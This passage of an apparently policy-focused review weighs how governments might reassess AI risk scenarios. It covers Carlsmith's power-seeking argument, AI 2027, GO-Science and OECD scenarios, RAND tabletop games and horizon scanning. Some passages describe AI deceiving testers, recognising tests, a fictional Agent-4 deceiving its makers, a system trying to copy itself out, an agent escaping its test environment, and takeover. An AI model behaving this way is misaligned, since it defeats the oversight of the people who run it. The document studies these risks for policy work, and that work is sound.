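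Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants in every group rated these harms as more likely than catastrophe.

One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, showed no such effect.

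This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. But the participants were members of the public who had read a few headlines, and the critics are at least as concerned about institutions. The research survey *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

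The second *International AI Safety Report* left out subjects such as bias and privacy. Bengio and colleagues explained that the narrower scope would complement other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel. This division of labour is reasonable if other bodies cover the omitted subjects, but otherwise the report is a clear example of crowding out.

The claim about companies' interests is harder to test. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps and questions each one. For example, ChatGPT may have caused both the investment boom and the alarm, in which case the alarm did not cause the boom. The link is still plausible, since Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent. But companies may also benefit from a warning that is true, so their interests are a reason to have someone independent check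 it.

The two sets of problems also partly overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. Transparency rules and incident reports help people who study discrimination as well as those who study loss of control. But ministers' time is limited, and a reviewing body could respond to this objection by publishing how it divides its staff and budget between present harms and radical scenarios.

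### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price proposes a slogan for risk management: the bigger the bang, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers estimated about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, including Challenger, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

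Price concludes that people who want to set aside an existential risk carry a much heavier burden of proof than those who want to examine it. Emergency room doctors similarly accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack.

The rule seems to set no lower limit on the probability that justifies preparing. If the loss in the worked example were a billion units instead of 1,000, preparing would be worthwhile at a probability of one in 50 million. Anyone could then justify any precaution by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising an astronomically large reward that the victim can't quite rule out. Sarma and colleagues similarly object that arguments from unequal costs, taken to extremes, can be used to justify almost any level of spending.

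Price replies that the problem doesn't arise for AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue against calculating with such numbers. An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable past events and no precise model. Their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

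So Price's reply works only for people who give these estimates some weight. As he partly acknowledges, his analogy with Challenger has the same limitation, because the engineers who gave the warning had designed the rockets themselves, while AGI doesn't exist yet.

A review needs only a rough judgement that a scenario's probability might cross some threshold, and it costs a small fraction of full preparation. It also offers some protection against Pascal's mugging, in which someone uses a tiny chance of an enormous catastrophe to demand money. A ministry can ask what evidence would make the threat more or less likely, and refuse to spend anything further if there is none. It can also cap spending in advance, so that describing a larger catastrophe doesn't unlock a larger budget. The same rules should apply to enormous promised benefits, since someone could argue that any delay to AI might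 deprive billions of people of a cure for ageing.

### Scenarios that fit any evidence, and alarms that came to nothing

Some scenarios seem compatible with whatever happens, because misbehavior by an AI system is evidence of danger, while a system that behaves well may be hiding its intentions until it is powerful enough to succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor say this view treats deceptive AI as a ticking time bomb that no test could detect. They instead regard deception as an engineering problem and note that evaluators already test for it.

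The view that AI is a normal technology can also accommodate evidence that seems to count against it. When a model does very well on a benchmark, proponents can answer that benchmarks don't measure usefulness in the real world. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledges that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

Both sides have nevertheless said what would count against their views. In the joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if within a decade people develop and deploy AI that matches top humans at virtually everything. The AI 2027 group gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for developing such a system. Both groups also called for measurements that could show in advance which future is approaching.

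The objection to reassessment succeeds if a scenario implies nothing observable before the disaster. Apparent warning signs would be just as likely whether or not the scenario was real, so a review could not help. A ministry would have to base its decision about whether to prepare on other grounds, such as whether the same precautions protect against something it can observe.

A related complaint is that people have raised alarms about technology many times before. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, which found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. Alarms can also lead to bad policy, as Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). In 1995 a US senator introduced a bill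 whose first draft would have criminalised putting any information about bomb-making on the internet. The American government also restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, but it later backed down, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

A poor record of warnings should lower the probability that assessors give to the next one, but it isn't a reason to stop the reviews, because even a useful warning system for a rare event will usually give false warnings. In the worked example, 99 of the 107 warnings are false and the review is still worth doing. For extinction, the record is also biased, since nobody would survive to record a correct warning.

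The more often a ministry reviews these scenarios, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. If it holds two reviews a year for five years, and each has an independent 10% chance of a false warning, it has a 65% chance of at least one. If it responds each time with expensive preparations, critics will reasonably object, and officials may ignore the next warning. It should therefore usually respond to a first warning by looking more closely.

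### Slow diffusion and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a detailed alternative to planning around radical scenarios. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to use the products, and argue that the last two take decades. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but their use accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Safety concerns also slow the adoption of AI. An AI tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in tests by its developer, Epic, but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In development, it had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to learn from such failures and to trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in smaller ones.

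They want governments to focus on resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, instead of restricting who can obtain powerful AI. In their 2026 essay, they argue that restrictions would delay access by a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. They would prefer governments to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and pay people to find weaknesses in the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids.

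Slow diffusion is a good argument against a sudden economic transformation, but a weaker one against the other scenarios. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for companies to adopt it. Their 2025 essay also located the risks mainly in the use of AI, not its development. Yet the agent that escaped its test environment in the summer of 2026 did so before anyone had deployed it in a hospital or bank. However, staff stopped the AI Security Institute's own incident, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in layered defences.

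Resilience also takes time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan say that it needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and that the American government is bad at these things. An early start is therefore more important, even if AI spreads slowly.

Some resilience measures also conflict with other precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and openly available models because these let defenders everywhere use powerful AI, but they say the same policies could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. A government that follows their advice will need someone to monitor whether it does.

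Their later work moves further towards reassessment. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defended using the "normal technology" framework unless and until some discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems recursively improving themselves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will regularly test whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, to give early warning of self-improvement. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents had produced.

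In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 group disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly and that people could control it safely without first getting its goals right. Although the two groups disagree about what governments would find, they agreed in Asterisk that governments should develop the expertise to track AI and watch for an intelligence explosion that a company keeps secret.

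### The evidence dilemma and the charge of delay

According to Bengio and colleagues, the evidence dilemma arises because AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks emerges. Suppose a government requires companies to test every model for dangerous behaviour before release. If researchers later find that models behave better when they recognise a test, the law will have given false reassurance, and companies and regulators will have built their routines around it. But if the government waits until researchers know which tests work, people may use dangerous models in the meantime.

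Reassessment helps with the first danger, because a government can make a rule expire unless a review finds that it works. It helps with the second only if the government acts between reviews. Sarma and colleagues suggest starting with investments that are useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination. Narayanan and Kapoor add that officials should judge a policy partly by how much evidence it will produce.

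Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the time for regular reassessment has passed. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems through training and don't understand them well enough to choose their goals. A system that behaves helpfully while it is weak might pursue different goals once it is far more capable than people, and it could then defeat any attempt to stop it. Engineers couldn't learn from the first failure as they normally do, because nobody would survive it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international halt to superintelligence development.

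They also think it is much easier to predict where this course leads than when it will get there. On their view, moving the expected date of AGI from 2029 to 2033 does not address the concern about the outcome. Companies keep building more capable systems during each six-month review, and there may never be a warning that is both clear enough to persuade everyone and early enough to act on.

The worked example supports Yudkowsky and Soares if they are right about the probability. The review is of no use to someone who starts above 8.4%, and they start far above it. Delay can also do harm at lower probabilities. At 5%, preparing at once gains 15 units on average, while waiting for the review and preparing only after a warning gains 18.65 before subtracting the review's cost. But if waiting means that preparing saves only 40% of the loss instead of half, the gain from waiting falls to 14.65,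 and preparing at once is better.

Less pessimistic researchers share some of these worries. Sarma and colleagues write that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, governments may have to make their most important decisions before the central questions are answered. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Robert Kennedy's belief that the United States would have taken a far riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if forced to decide within 24 hours. They expect some preparations, such as agreements to share power, to be feasible only before an intelligence explosion begins. The 2009 AAAI panel also never set a date to reconsider its advice, which gives the charge of delay some support.

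However, the case for an immediate halt depends on claims that other researchers dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the AI 2027 group that alignment, the problem of training AI to act on human values and intentions, remains unsolved. But they think other safeguards can keep people in control. They also think a ban would be hard to enforce and would leave powerful AI in very few hands. Governments that are unsure who is right can't settle the disagreement by adopting the more frightening view, but they can start preparing now and use the review to decide whether to expand, change or stop the work.

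A halt to AI development would also need reviews. Governments would have to decide which systems it covers, check whether other countries are complying and agree on what evidence would allow development to resume. Controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, even though inspectors could look for enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. If a halt might one day be necessary, negotiators and engineers would have to start working out how to verify it long before reviewers concluded that it was needed.

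## Writing scenarios that evidence can confirm or undermine, and rehearsing them

Nobody can reassess "AI might take over" or "AI will cure disease", because neither phrase describes anything that should have happened by a particular date. To make a fear or hope like this reviewable, a writer has to supply five things. For the hope about medicine, they might look like this:

1. A defined end state: by the end of 2035, new medicines reach patients in half the time they took in 2025.
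2. A chain of steps: AI systems propose better drug candidates, more of those candidates succeed in trials, the trials run faster, and regulators keep up with the applications.
3. An observable for each step: for the second step, the share of AI-designed candidates that pass mid-stage trials.
4. A date for each observable: a clear rise in that share by 2030.
5. A statement of what would count against the scenario: AI-designed candidates fail as often as any others.

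The fifth item stops the writer from treating every result as confirmation. The chain also shows where a hope is failing. If AI produced better candidates but trials took as long as before, a health ministry would know to work on trials.

### Six steps to an AI takeover

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, broke the argument for fearing an AI takeover into six premises. He worries that a capable AI system whose goals conflict with people's might try to gain and keep power over them, because money, computers and influence help with almost any goal. He asked whether the premises would come true by 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the answer.

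The "strategic AI systems" in the table are the kind Carlsmith has in mind. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. The table's first two columns paraphrase Carlsmith, and the last two illustrate how an assessor could make each step checkable.

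| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability if the earlier steps are true | Something to look for | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build strategic AI systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | By 2030, agents run month-long projects in many fields | Agents still need people to define and check each task |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | By 2030, firms that use such agents beat firms that use simpler tools | Simpler tools do the most valuable work as cheaply |
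| Systems that never seek power are much harder to build than attractive systems that sometimes do | 40% | In 2030, new models still deceive testers despite training against it | One training method ends the deception and keeps working on larger models |
| Deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | By 2035, the cost of the worst incidents has risen a hundredfold | Incidents stay small while use grows |
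| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | After serious incidents, people fail to regain control of some systems | People regain control quickly each time |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Nothing; this is mostly a judgement about values | A convincing argument that such a future would be good |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

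Carlsmith is unsure of these numbers. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had reconsidered. Anyone who plans to repeat an assessment should record changes to the estimate for each premise as well as to the total.

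Suppose an assessor concludes from the progress since 2021 that the first step is now 95% likely. If nothing else changes, the total rises only to 7.5%, and it would reach 7.9% even if the first step were certain. The third and fifth steps have much more room to rise, and doubling either one would double the total. An assessor who followed only the growth of AI capabilities would therefore be tracking a step that can't change the total much by itself.

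But other steps would probably change. Carlsmith expects people to correct many failures as they occur, through product recalls, laws and international agreements. He adds that they would have less time if AI systems automated AI research and capabilities rose very quickly. So evidence that strategic AI systems will arrive soon, and by that route, should raise the probability of the fifth step as well as the first.

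Later researchers divided the argument differently to attach evidence to it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) treats situational awareness as a separate claim, namely that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Testers can look for this directly, and models now regularly recognise tests, so an assessor could already mark the claim as partly confirmed without drawing any conclusion about a takeover.

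### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Each of Carlsmith's percentages assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, and he warns that people may not fully imagine what they would believe in that world. For example, he gives the fourth step, trillion-dollar damage of this kind, a 65% chance, which makes the chance of all first four steps about 13.5%. Someone asked without preparation how likely such damage is might reasonably answer 13.5%. If they then used that figure in the chain instead of 65%, they would count the first three steps twice, and the total would fall from 5% to about 1%.

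A writer can also make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, because many people hesitate to give 98% or 99% to any claim about the future. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, and twenty to 12%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, because he was already used to the longer version. Using very few steps is also risky, since someone answering a single question such as "Will AI take over?" can overlook that several things all have to go wrong.

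The product covers only one route to the end state. People might also build strategic AI systems without strong incentives, for example out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit the premises.

Vivid detail can make a scenario seem more likely than it is. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes a scenario called Take-Off, in which the American government controls access to the best AI systems and the public gets them about six months late. In the scenario, a leaked memo suggests that the leading system tried to copy itself to an outside server. Each detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely, because it is one more thing that has to happen. People who judge the detailed story more likely than a simpler version of it commit what psychologists call the conjunction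 fallacy.

The way writers choose scenarios can add to the problem. The Brussels think tank CFG picked the five scenarios in *The future of AI* partly because they were thought-provoking. That is a good reason to discuss a scenario, but it has no bearing on whether the scenario will happen.

### Three ways to write scenarios

GO-Science prepared its *AI 2030 Scenarios* quickly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit and published them in April 2025. After consulting more than 70 experts, the team chose five factors that were both important and uncertain: AI's capability, who has access to it, its safety, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Two extremes for each factor gave 32 combinations. The team removed those that didn't make sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

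This method makes writers consider pairings they might otherwise overlook, such as very capable AI that few people use. The resulting scenarios are for testing policies, so GO-Science left out any British government action and didn't estimate how likely each scenario was. In 2023 it also deliberately left out any largely favourable scenario. The 2026 edition added one called Augmented Growth, in which AI brings an economic boom and people stay involved in most decisions.

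The British scenarios would be hard to tell apart at first. In two of the 2026 scenarios AI progress slows after 2028, and in Take-Off the leading systems surpass human experts from 2029, so measurements of capability in 2027 might fit all three. GO-Science asks policymakers to work out for themselves what to measure to know which future they are moving towards.

The scores are also hard to compare over time. GO-Science rates each factor from 1 to 5, but in the 2026 edition even the lowest capability score means AI substantially better than what existed that year. When the "Wild West" scenario of 2023 became Open Frontier, its capability score fell from 3 to 1, although the AI in the new version may well be more capable. GO-Science published a table of such changes, which helps, but a fixed scale would have let readers see how its expectations had changed.

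Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, relied more on measurement. Writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, they described four levels of AI in 2030, partly by the length of task that it can complete:

- If progress stalls, AI does tasks that take a person hours, but needs detailed prompts and checking.
- If progress slows, AI does clearly defined tasks that take hours or days.
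- If progress continues, AI does many professional tasks that take a month, with people giving general directions.
- If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks.

They also scored each scenario on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, and added eight variants, including "Forgetful AI", which is based on the scenario of continued progress. They assigned no probabilities, and the experts they consulted agreed that the evidence couldn't rule out any of the four scenarios.

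When levels of AI are described this concretely, evidence can show that the descriptions are wrong. The stalled scenario kept AI at roughly its level of October 2025, the cut-off for the paper's evidence. The agents that worked for days with little instruction in 2026 suggest that AI has already passed that level. Progress could still stall, but Hobbs and colleagues would have to revise the scenario so that it stalls at a higher level.

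A government that consults both the GO-Science and OECD scenarios should not count them as two independent opinions. GO-Science cites the OECD paper and thanks Hobbs for advice or peer review. In its middle trajectory, as in the OECD's third scenario, AI completes tasks that take a person about a month.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors, takes a very different approach and tells one story, much of it month by month. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses each generation of AI agents to speed up the research that produces the next. China steals one of the models, and the two countries race. During 2027 the agents go from superhuman programmers to superhuman researchers. OpenBrain's staff then find signs that the latest model, Agent-4, has goals of its own and has been deceiving them. After a memo leaks, a committee of company leaders and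 government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

The story has two endings. In one, the committee presses on to stay ahead of China, and AI systems later kill almost everyone. In the other, the committee brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems whose reasoning people can follow. Humans keep control of AI in this ending, but a very small group gains enormous power over everyone else.

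*AI 2027* gives many dates, so readers can compare it with events, and its authors have since revised their expectations. The dates are easy to misread. The story follows roughly the path its authors thought most likely, but when they published it, their median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035. Someone can think 2027 is the most likely single year for AGI and still think it will probably arrive later.

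Kokotajlo had already tried the method in 2021, with a scenario that he and Lifland say correctly anticipated the rise of chatbots, broad American controls on chip exports and training runs that cost $100 million. That is impressive, but the list of successes is their own, and a fair test would also count the misses.

### Covering the main disagreements with a few scenarios

Thirty-two scenarios are too many for a ministry to follow. Sarma and colleagues offer a way to choose among them by tracing much of the disagreement about AGI to three questions.

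On capability, they ask whether developers can reach AGI by enlarging and refining current systems, or will need something fundamentally new. They suggest watching whether models that cost $10 billion or more each to train can cope with unfamiliar problems, cause and effect, and long chains of reasoning. Higher scores on familiar tests won't settle the question, because both sides expect those.

A second disagreement concerns how quickly AGI would spread through the economy. Sarma and colleagues think this may be the hardest to settle gradually, because early evidence can be used to support either side. In a 2025 trial by the testing organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. People who expect slow diffusion can cite the lost time, but those who expect fast diffusion can reply that a far more capable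 system would overcome such obstacles itself.

The last question is how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level, a process researchers call takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as one that reaches superintelligence within minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures takeoff by economic output. In his "slow" takeoff, the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, which would still be far faster than any growth in history. Others expect shortages of hardware, data or ideas to hold AI back for a decade or more.

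The best evidence about takeoff would be the share of AI research that AI systems carry out. Even this is ambiguous, because companies might need more automation just to maintain the current pace. The companies also own the most useful records, such as logs of who or what wrote the code.

Two answers about capability, two about spread and three about takeoff make 12 combinations. Many can be set aside for now, because takeoff isn't yet an issue if current methods fall short of AGI. Four illustrative scenarios cover most of the rest.

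| Scenario | Are current methods enough? | How fast does AI spread? | How fast does it then improve? | Evidence to expect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | No | Slowly | Not yet relevant | Larger models stop improving on unfamiliar problems |
| Visible transformation | Yes | Quickly | Over years | Productivity rises across many industries |
| Hidden acceleration | Yes | Slowly | Within months | AI companies automate research and speed up, while the wider economy barely changes |
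| Rapid change everywhere | Yes | Quickly | Within months | Both research and productivity speed up |

None of the four scenarios covers an AI that reaches human level and then barely improves for a decade, but a fifth could. Someone who disagrees with all four can still say which cell is wrong.

The table also helps to find gaps in existing sets of scenarios. Sarma and colleagues report that some researchers are especially worried about rapid progress inside AI companies with little effect on the economy, because outsiders would see so little of it. GO-Science's 2026 edition has no such scenario. It generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more use, though it acknowledges that one could rise without the other. The 2023 edition included a scenario with the highest capability score and low use, but the AI in it was openly available, and GO-Science later merged that scenario into Take-Off.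 *AI 2027* comes closer, since OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research.

### Rehearsing a scenario

The simplest rehearsals are done on paper, and GO-Science suggests three. Officials can pick a future they want and work backwards to the present, test an existing policy against every scenario, or ask how a sudden shock would affect their plans. In one of its example shocks, the safety checks agreed between governments and AI companies turn out not to work.

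Britain's health department tried this with three of the five scenarios from 2026. It assumed AI would be highly capable and asked how the health and care system would cope, then interviewed clinicians, regulators and people from the AI industry about whether the stories were credible. Using only those three kept the exercise focused on difficult futures, but it left out the two scenarios in which AI progress slows, so nobody tested what would happen if the department relied on AI that never became good enough.

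A tabletop exercise adds people who have to make decisions together under time pressure. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" series, in which each scenario is both an acute crisis for American security and a sign that transformative AI may be approaching. The players act as the president's senior security advisers and discuss what the crisis means and what to recommend. A facilitator playing the national security adviser leads the discussion.

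Girven, a member of the RAND team, reported 52 games in a year, using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. A game lasts about two hours, so there were about 13 players per game on average. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

RAND repeats its scenarios with different groups. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) drew on four runs of the same crisis. Repetition helps to distinguish a weakness in government plans from the habits of one group of players.

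The most useful findings concern what players lacked. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) concluded that the United States could prepare better by tracking the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, watching for biological threats earlier, and strengthening intelligence and counterintelligence, and they proposed playbooks for using these capabilities. Officials can check each finding outside the game by asking which agency does the work now and how quickly it could act.

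Another game, Intelligence Rising, covers AI development over a longer period. Players represent AI companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China, and decide how to compete or cooperate as the technology advances. Facilitators who ran 43 games over four years reported that races between the players were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. They also reported that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their governments, and that AI capabilities could change very quickly.

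These findings are facilitators' observations of a game designed around competition between states and companies. If players raced in 40 of the 43 games, that would not mean a 93% chance of a race in reality, because the designers chose the roles, the rules and what players could gain by winning. Players also know that nobody will die if they gamble. More games would give a better estimate of what happens in the game, but would not make the game more like the world.

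A single game can still reveal a gap. If none of the players knows who has the authority to shut down a data centre, officials should check the law before buying anything, since the players may not have known about an existing power. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise that Canada's Privy Council Office helped to run in spring 2025. It involved more of the relevant people, with participants from government, universities and business.

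### Scenarios that change what they describe

Companies, investors and governments read AI scenarios and may act on them. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, began by describing past progress. The American semiconductor industry then used the trend as a baseline for its plans, and each firm knew that if it didn't keep up with the trend, it would fall behind the others. Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

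A story about a race with China could work in a similar way if officials in both countries conclude that the other side has already decided to race. Optimistic forecasts can also speed up AI development by attracting money and talent. Moore's Law shows that such effects are possible, but not how strong they are for AI. Chipmakers had a precise target they all wanted to reach, whereas readers of *AI 2027* disagree about whether its events are possible and want to avoid at least one of its endings.

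A scenario can also lead people to prevent what it describes, and the warning may then look foolish. Carlsmith writes that in 1950 he would have expected more countries to have nuclear weapons by 2021, and more use of them, than turned out to be the case. Scenario writers can prepare for this by stating what they assume governments and companies will do. GO-Science's scenarios assume that the British government doesn't intervene. If it does intervene and a scenario fails to come true, the scenario may have been wrong, or it may have prompted the action that prevented it. Later assessors will need a record of what the government did to tell the difference.

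AI systems may also learn from these stories. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of public text, which can include fiction and research about AI that deceives its makers. GO-Science notes that models can pick up harmful patterns during training by imitation. Language models also help write about the future of AI. They drafted most of Sarma and colleagues' study, which human researchers directed, checked and revised.

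Keeping scenarios secret would avoid some of these effects, but it would also stop outsiders from pointing out mistakes or checking later whether the writers had changed their claims. Writers can instead reduce the harm by leaving out technical details that would help an attacker, and by describing how people might cooperate as carefully as how they might race.

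## Watching for early signs

An assessor with a good set of written scenarios knows where to look, but may miss anything the writers didn't imagine. Horizon scanning is supposed to find what they missed. Ecologists have run a scan every year since 2009, and researchers who study biotechnology risks later borrowed their procedure. Some of the results are now old enough to check.

### How a scan works

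*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes the 17th annual scan. Each of the 26 participants submitted two to five issues that few conservationists had heard of and that might affect wildlife within five to ten years. They also consulted an estimated 700 people. This produced 96 issues. The organisers set aside six about the current upheaval in research funding, which was outside the scan's scope, and merged duplicates, leaving 88.

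An issue should be neither too broad nor too narrow. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, showed their participants one topic at five levels of detail. Research that could either help or harm humanity was too broad, because it is already well known and can't be acted on. A single symposium was too narrow. Changes in the rules for "gain-of-function" experiments, which can make a pathogen more dangerous, were about right. In a scan of AI, "deception" would be too broad and one odd chat transcript too narrow, but "agents that leave instructions for later agents" might be about right.

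In the conservation scan, participants then privately scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for its novelty and possible impact. Scoring 88 issues is tiring, so the organisers handed out the list in three different orders so that the same issues didn't always come last. They converted the scores to ranks, since some people score everything generously. They also dropped issues that more than 55% of participants had already heard of, though participants could argue for keeping any of them.

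That left 35 issues. Each participant researched four or five that someone else had submitted, and the group met in September 2025 to discuss all 35. After discussing each issue, participants privately scored it again. The published list contains the 15 issues with the highest median ranks.

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) added rules to stop confident speakers from dominating. Whoever proposed an issue stayed quiet until at least three others had spoken. At least two "cynics" researched each issue beforehand. The organisers also secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative issues, and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. Six of the nine speculative proposals reached the shortlist, and four of those reached the final 20. An ordinary participant could expect to get, on average, about half an issue into the final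 20. Similar rules might have helped the 2009 AAAI panel, whose sceptical members mostly agreed with one another.

| Scan | Participants | Issues scored | Issues discussed | Issues published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioengineering, 2017 | 27 | 70 | 34 | 20 |
| Bioengineering, 2020 | 38, of whom 25 attended the workshop | 83 | 41 | 20 |
| Conservation, 2026 | 26 | 88 | 35 | 15 |

Discussion seems to matter a good deal. In the 2020 scan, 11 of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 before the workshop. Kemp and colleagues take this as evidence that deliberation changed people's minds. Some of the change may reflect who attended, since 13 of the people who scored the first list weren't at the workshop.

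Software can search far more text than a panel can read. But someone has to choose the search terms, and *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* points out that a new issue may not have established keywords yet. Experts also know about work that isn't online. Generative AI produced two of the issues submitted to the 2026 conservation scan. The organisers gave them extra scrutiny, and neither made the final 15.

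### Which issues materialised

The first conservation scan, in 2009, listed 15 issues. Ten years later, the scanners checked the scientific literature and news media to see what had become of them. *Ten Years On* reports widespread effects from five issues, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, moderate effects from six, and a low effect from one. The other three had not emerged.

Eleven out of 15 is a respectable result, but it's hard to interpret because the scanners assessed their own work and had no comparison list, such as the issues that participants had rejected in 2009. Any 15 plausible subjects would probably include some that became important. The review also can't show how many important developments the scan missed.

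Predicting when an issue will matter is harder than predicting which issues will. In 2017 Wintle and colleagues listed "platform technologies" for pandemics, methods that developers can quickly adapt to a new disease, among the issues most relevant more than ten years ahead. Less than three years later, researchers were testing COVID-19 vaccines based on such platforms. Kemp and colleagues reasonably count this among the issues that had developed. A health ministry that had planned its spending around the ten-year estimate would have invested far too late.

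The conservation scan included artificial superintelligence among its issues in 2016. Sutherland and colleagues report that it "has undergone a rapid development", but their evidence concerns AI that identifies species and processes images and sound recordings. They worry that such tools will draw money away from small organisations with local knowledge. That's a real effect of AI on conservation, but it isn't superintelligence. The 2016 scanners usefully drew attention to AI, but the later review credited them with a different and much easier prediction. Scanners could prevent this by writing down at the start what would count as the issue having emerged.

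Lists from repeated scans may not be comparable. The 2020 bioengineering list differed substantially from the 2017 one. Kemp and colleagues attribute this partly to changes in research, but they had also broadened the definition of bioengineering, and half of the participants were new. A new item on a list may therefore reflect different participants or a broader definition rather than a change in the field. Scanning is good for finding things to watch, but telling whether they are changing requires measuring the same things repeatedly.

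### Canaries for AI

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a way to choose what to measure. They were dissatisfied with surveys that ask experts when AI will reach some level, because the answers don't show why the experts disagree or what would change their minds. They also thought projects tracking AI progress collected many measurements without working out which ones mattered most.

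Their method starts with an event, such as AI that outperforms people at every task. Experts from several disciplines list milestones on the way to it, then draw a diagram with arrows from each milestone to the ones that depend on it. A milestone with many arrows leading out of it is called a "canary", after the birds coal miners took underground to warn them of bad air. If researchers reach it, several other advances may follow.

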